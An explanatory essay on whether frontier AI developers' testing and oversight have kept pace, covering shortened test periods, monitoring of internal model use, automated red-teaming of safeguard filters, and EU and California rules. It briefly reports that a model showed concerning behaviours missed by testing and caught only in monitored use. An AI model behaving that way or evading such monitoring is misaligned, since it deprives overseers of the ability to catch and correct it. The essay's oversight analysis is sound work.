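
In the best-known account of shrinking tests, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. Someone who had tested GPT-4 said that testing revealed some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had balanced speed and thoroughness well. Testers made similar complaints to Axios in July 2026.

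The people who gave these accounts would probably always like more time, and OpenAI has not published the records needed to settle the matter. The shorter period is harmless if automated tests do in three days what people used to do in three months. But automation mostly speeds up tests that someone has already designed, and helps less with faults that testers find only after weeks of working with a model.

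Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview shows the limits of a short test. Before letting staff use the model in agentic tools, the company increased scrutiny by adding a 24-hour period in which specialists ran about a dozen kinds of assessment at once. This testing missed the most concerning behaviors, which appeared only during monitored internal use, according to hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's documentation, in *Section 4a*.

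Even good tests can miss rare behavior. Suppose a model does something alarming once in 100,000 tasks. A day of testing that covers 10,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of revealing it. If employees then give the model a million tasks, they will encounter the behavior about ten times, and monitoring can catch it if someone reads the alerts. A short test before release is therefore much safer when close monitoring follows it, and a developer that cuts both loses the chance to catch the behavior at either stage.

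Figures on staff and budgets are scarce. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected its security standard to require about 5% to 10% of employees to work on security and related tasks, but that work is mostly about protecting models from theft, not testing them. OpenAI said that GPT-5 went through 5,000 hours of red-teaming before its release in August 2025. That could mean 125 people working for one week or ten people working for three months, and the longer effort would be far more likely to uncover problems that are slow to appear. Neither figure shows whether effort has kept up with the number of models, their abilities or the number of people using them.

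### Success, competition or automation?

There is little evidence that developers test less because their models have done well. Anthropic said it lengthened the interval between tests in 2024 because its teams were rushed, and dropped its pause commitment in 2026 because of competition and the political climate. OpenAI attributed its shorter tests to automation. Companies are unlikely to admit complacency, so these explanations can't rule it out, but the pressure to release quickly would be enough to cause these changes on its own.

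A good record affects the conclusions developers and reviewers draw. Anthropic uses experience with earlier models to argue that new ones are unlikely to have hidden faults, and METR became more confident after weeks of uneventful public use. If those conclusions later justify lighter testing, the good record will have reduced scrutiny indirectly. The reported evidence doesn't show that this has happened.

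Anthropic's red-teaming work is a good example of how to automate a check. The company runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, and it set a goal of building an automated system at least as good as all the participants together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company compared the system with bounties on its biological-weapons filters between April 20 and September 11, 2026, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early.

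Anthropic now has two checks instead of one if it keeps the bounties. If it ends them, it will have replaced hundreds of people with one system, but it was right to measure that system first. It would still be wise to keep some human attackers, who can probably find weaknesses that the automated system misses, as Litvak's AI reviewers complemented one another. Anthropic itself also judged the comparison.

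### Scrutiny that held up or increased

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. At that rate, a company making 10,000 code changes a month would make 1,200 without a human steering or contributing.

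The figure is evidence that the leading developers have not handed their work over to AI. It is less informative about scrutiny, because telling an agent what to build counts as steering even if the person never reads the result, and someone may still have carefully reviewed a change that needed no steering. DeepMind gave the figure when discussing whether AI was speeding up its research. Without a comparable figure from a year earlier, nobody can tell whether human involvement is falling.

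Other developments at Anthropic point toward more scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the company, writes that independent evaluators have begun working inside it with access similar to an employee's. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy no longer contains a general promise to pause, so the company did more than it had committed to, but it can also reverse this voluntary decision at any time. Because the pause concerns new models, it does not by itself lead to more testing of the old ones.

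These checks grew while the models were succeeding commercially and technically, probably because more capable models are more dangerous when they fail, whatever their track record. A better model makes fewer mistakes, which often gives an ordinary company reason to check less, but it can give a developer worried about catastrophic misuse or sabotage reason to check more.

### What the law requires

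Several laws now require some form of continued scrutiny, but the European Union has postponed its broadest requirements. The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply in August 2026. They are now due to apply in December 2027 for most such systems and in August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

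| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them | Postponed |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organizations using these systems must assign trained overseers with real authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months | Postponed |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Developers must collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its life | Postponed |
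| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers that sign must keep their risk assessments of the most advanced models up to date | In effect |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models and disclose serious incidents to the state | In force since January 2026 |

Article 14 is unusual in explicitly addressing automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It requires that overseers be able to stay aware of this bias, but Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with forewarned programmers suggests that awareness alone is a weak remedy. Article 26 could do more, because a company can't easily claim it gave someone the time and authority to oversee a system if that person has six seconds for each decision. Neither article requires anyone to measure what share of a system's errors overseers catch.

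The code of practice comes closest to a legal re-testing schedule. It sets out how developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Developers that sign it agree to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, including one for unchanged models. That exception avoids pointless paperwork, but an unchanged model can still become riskier when users find new ways to exploit it. The code separately requires an update when a developer has reason to think its earlier safety argument no longer holds.

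California's law relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one, review its safety framework every year, and send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not set a minimum time for testing. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the same information as the summaries California requires and the reports under the European code, so future managers could not end all of this reporting by rewriting the company's policy.

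Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes that federal law go further and require developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. RBC's *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026) reports that the plan includes a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days after a developer trains a new frontier model.

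A mandatory wait would guarantee testers time, which none of the three companies' policies does. A company that must wait two months anyway gains little by cutting its tests to three days. The wait would not ensure that anyone used the time well, and it would not affect models already on the market, which would still depend on the risk assessments and audits in the rest of the plan.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The objection has some force, since audits and resident evaluators take up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of Anthropic's. It fits the waiting period less well, because that would fall mainly on the few companies that train the most advanced models, including Anthropic. Lawmakers could reduce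 the problem by exempting small developers, as California's law largely does, and by having someone other than the leading companies choose the evaluators.
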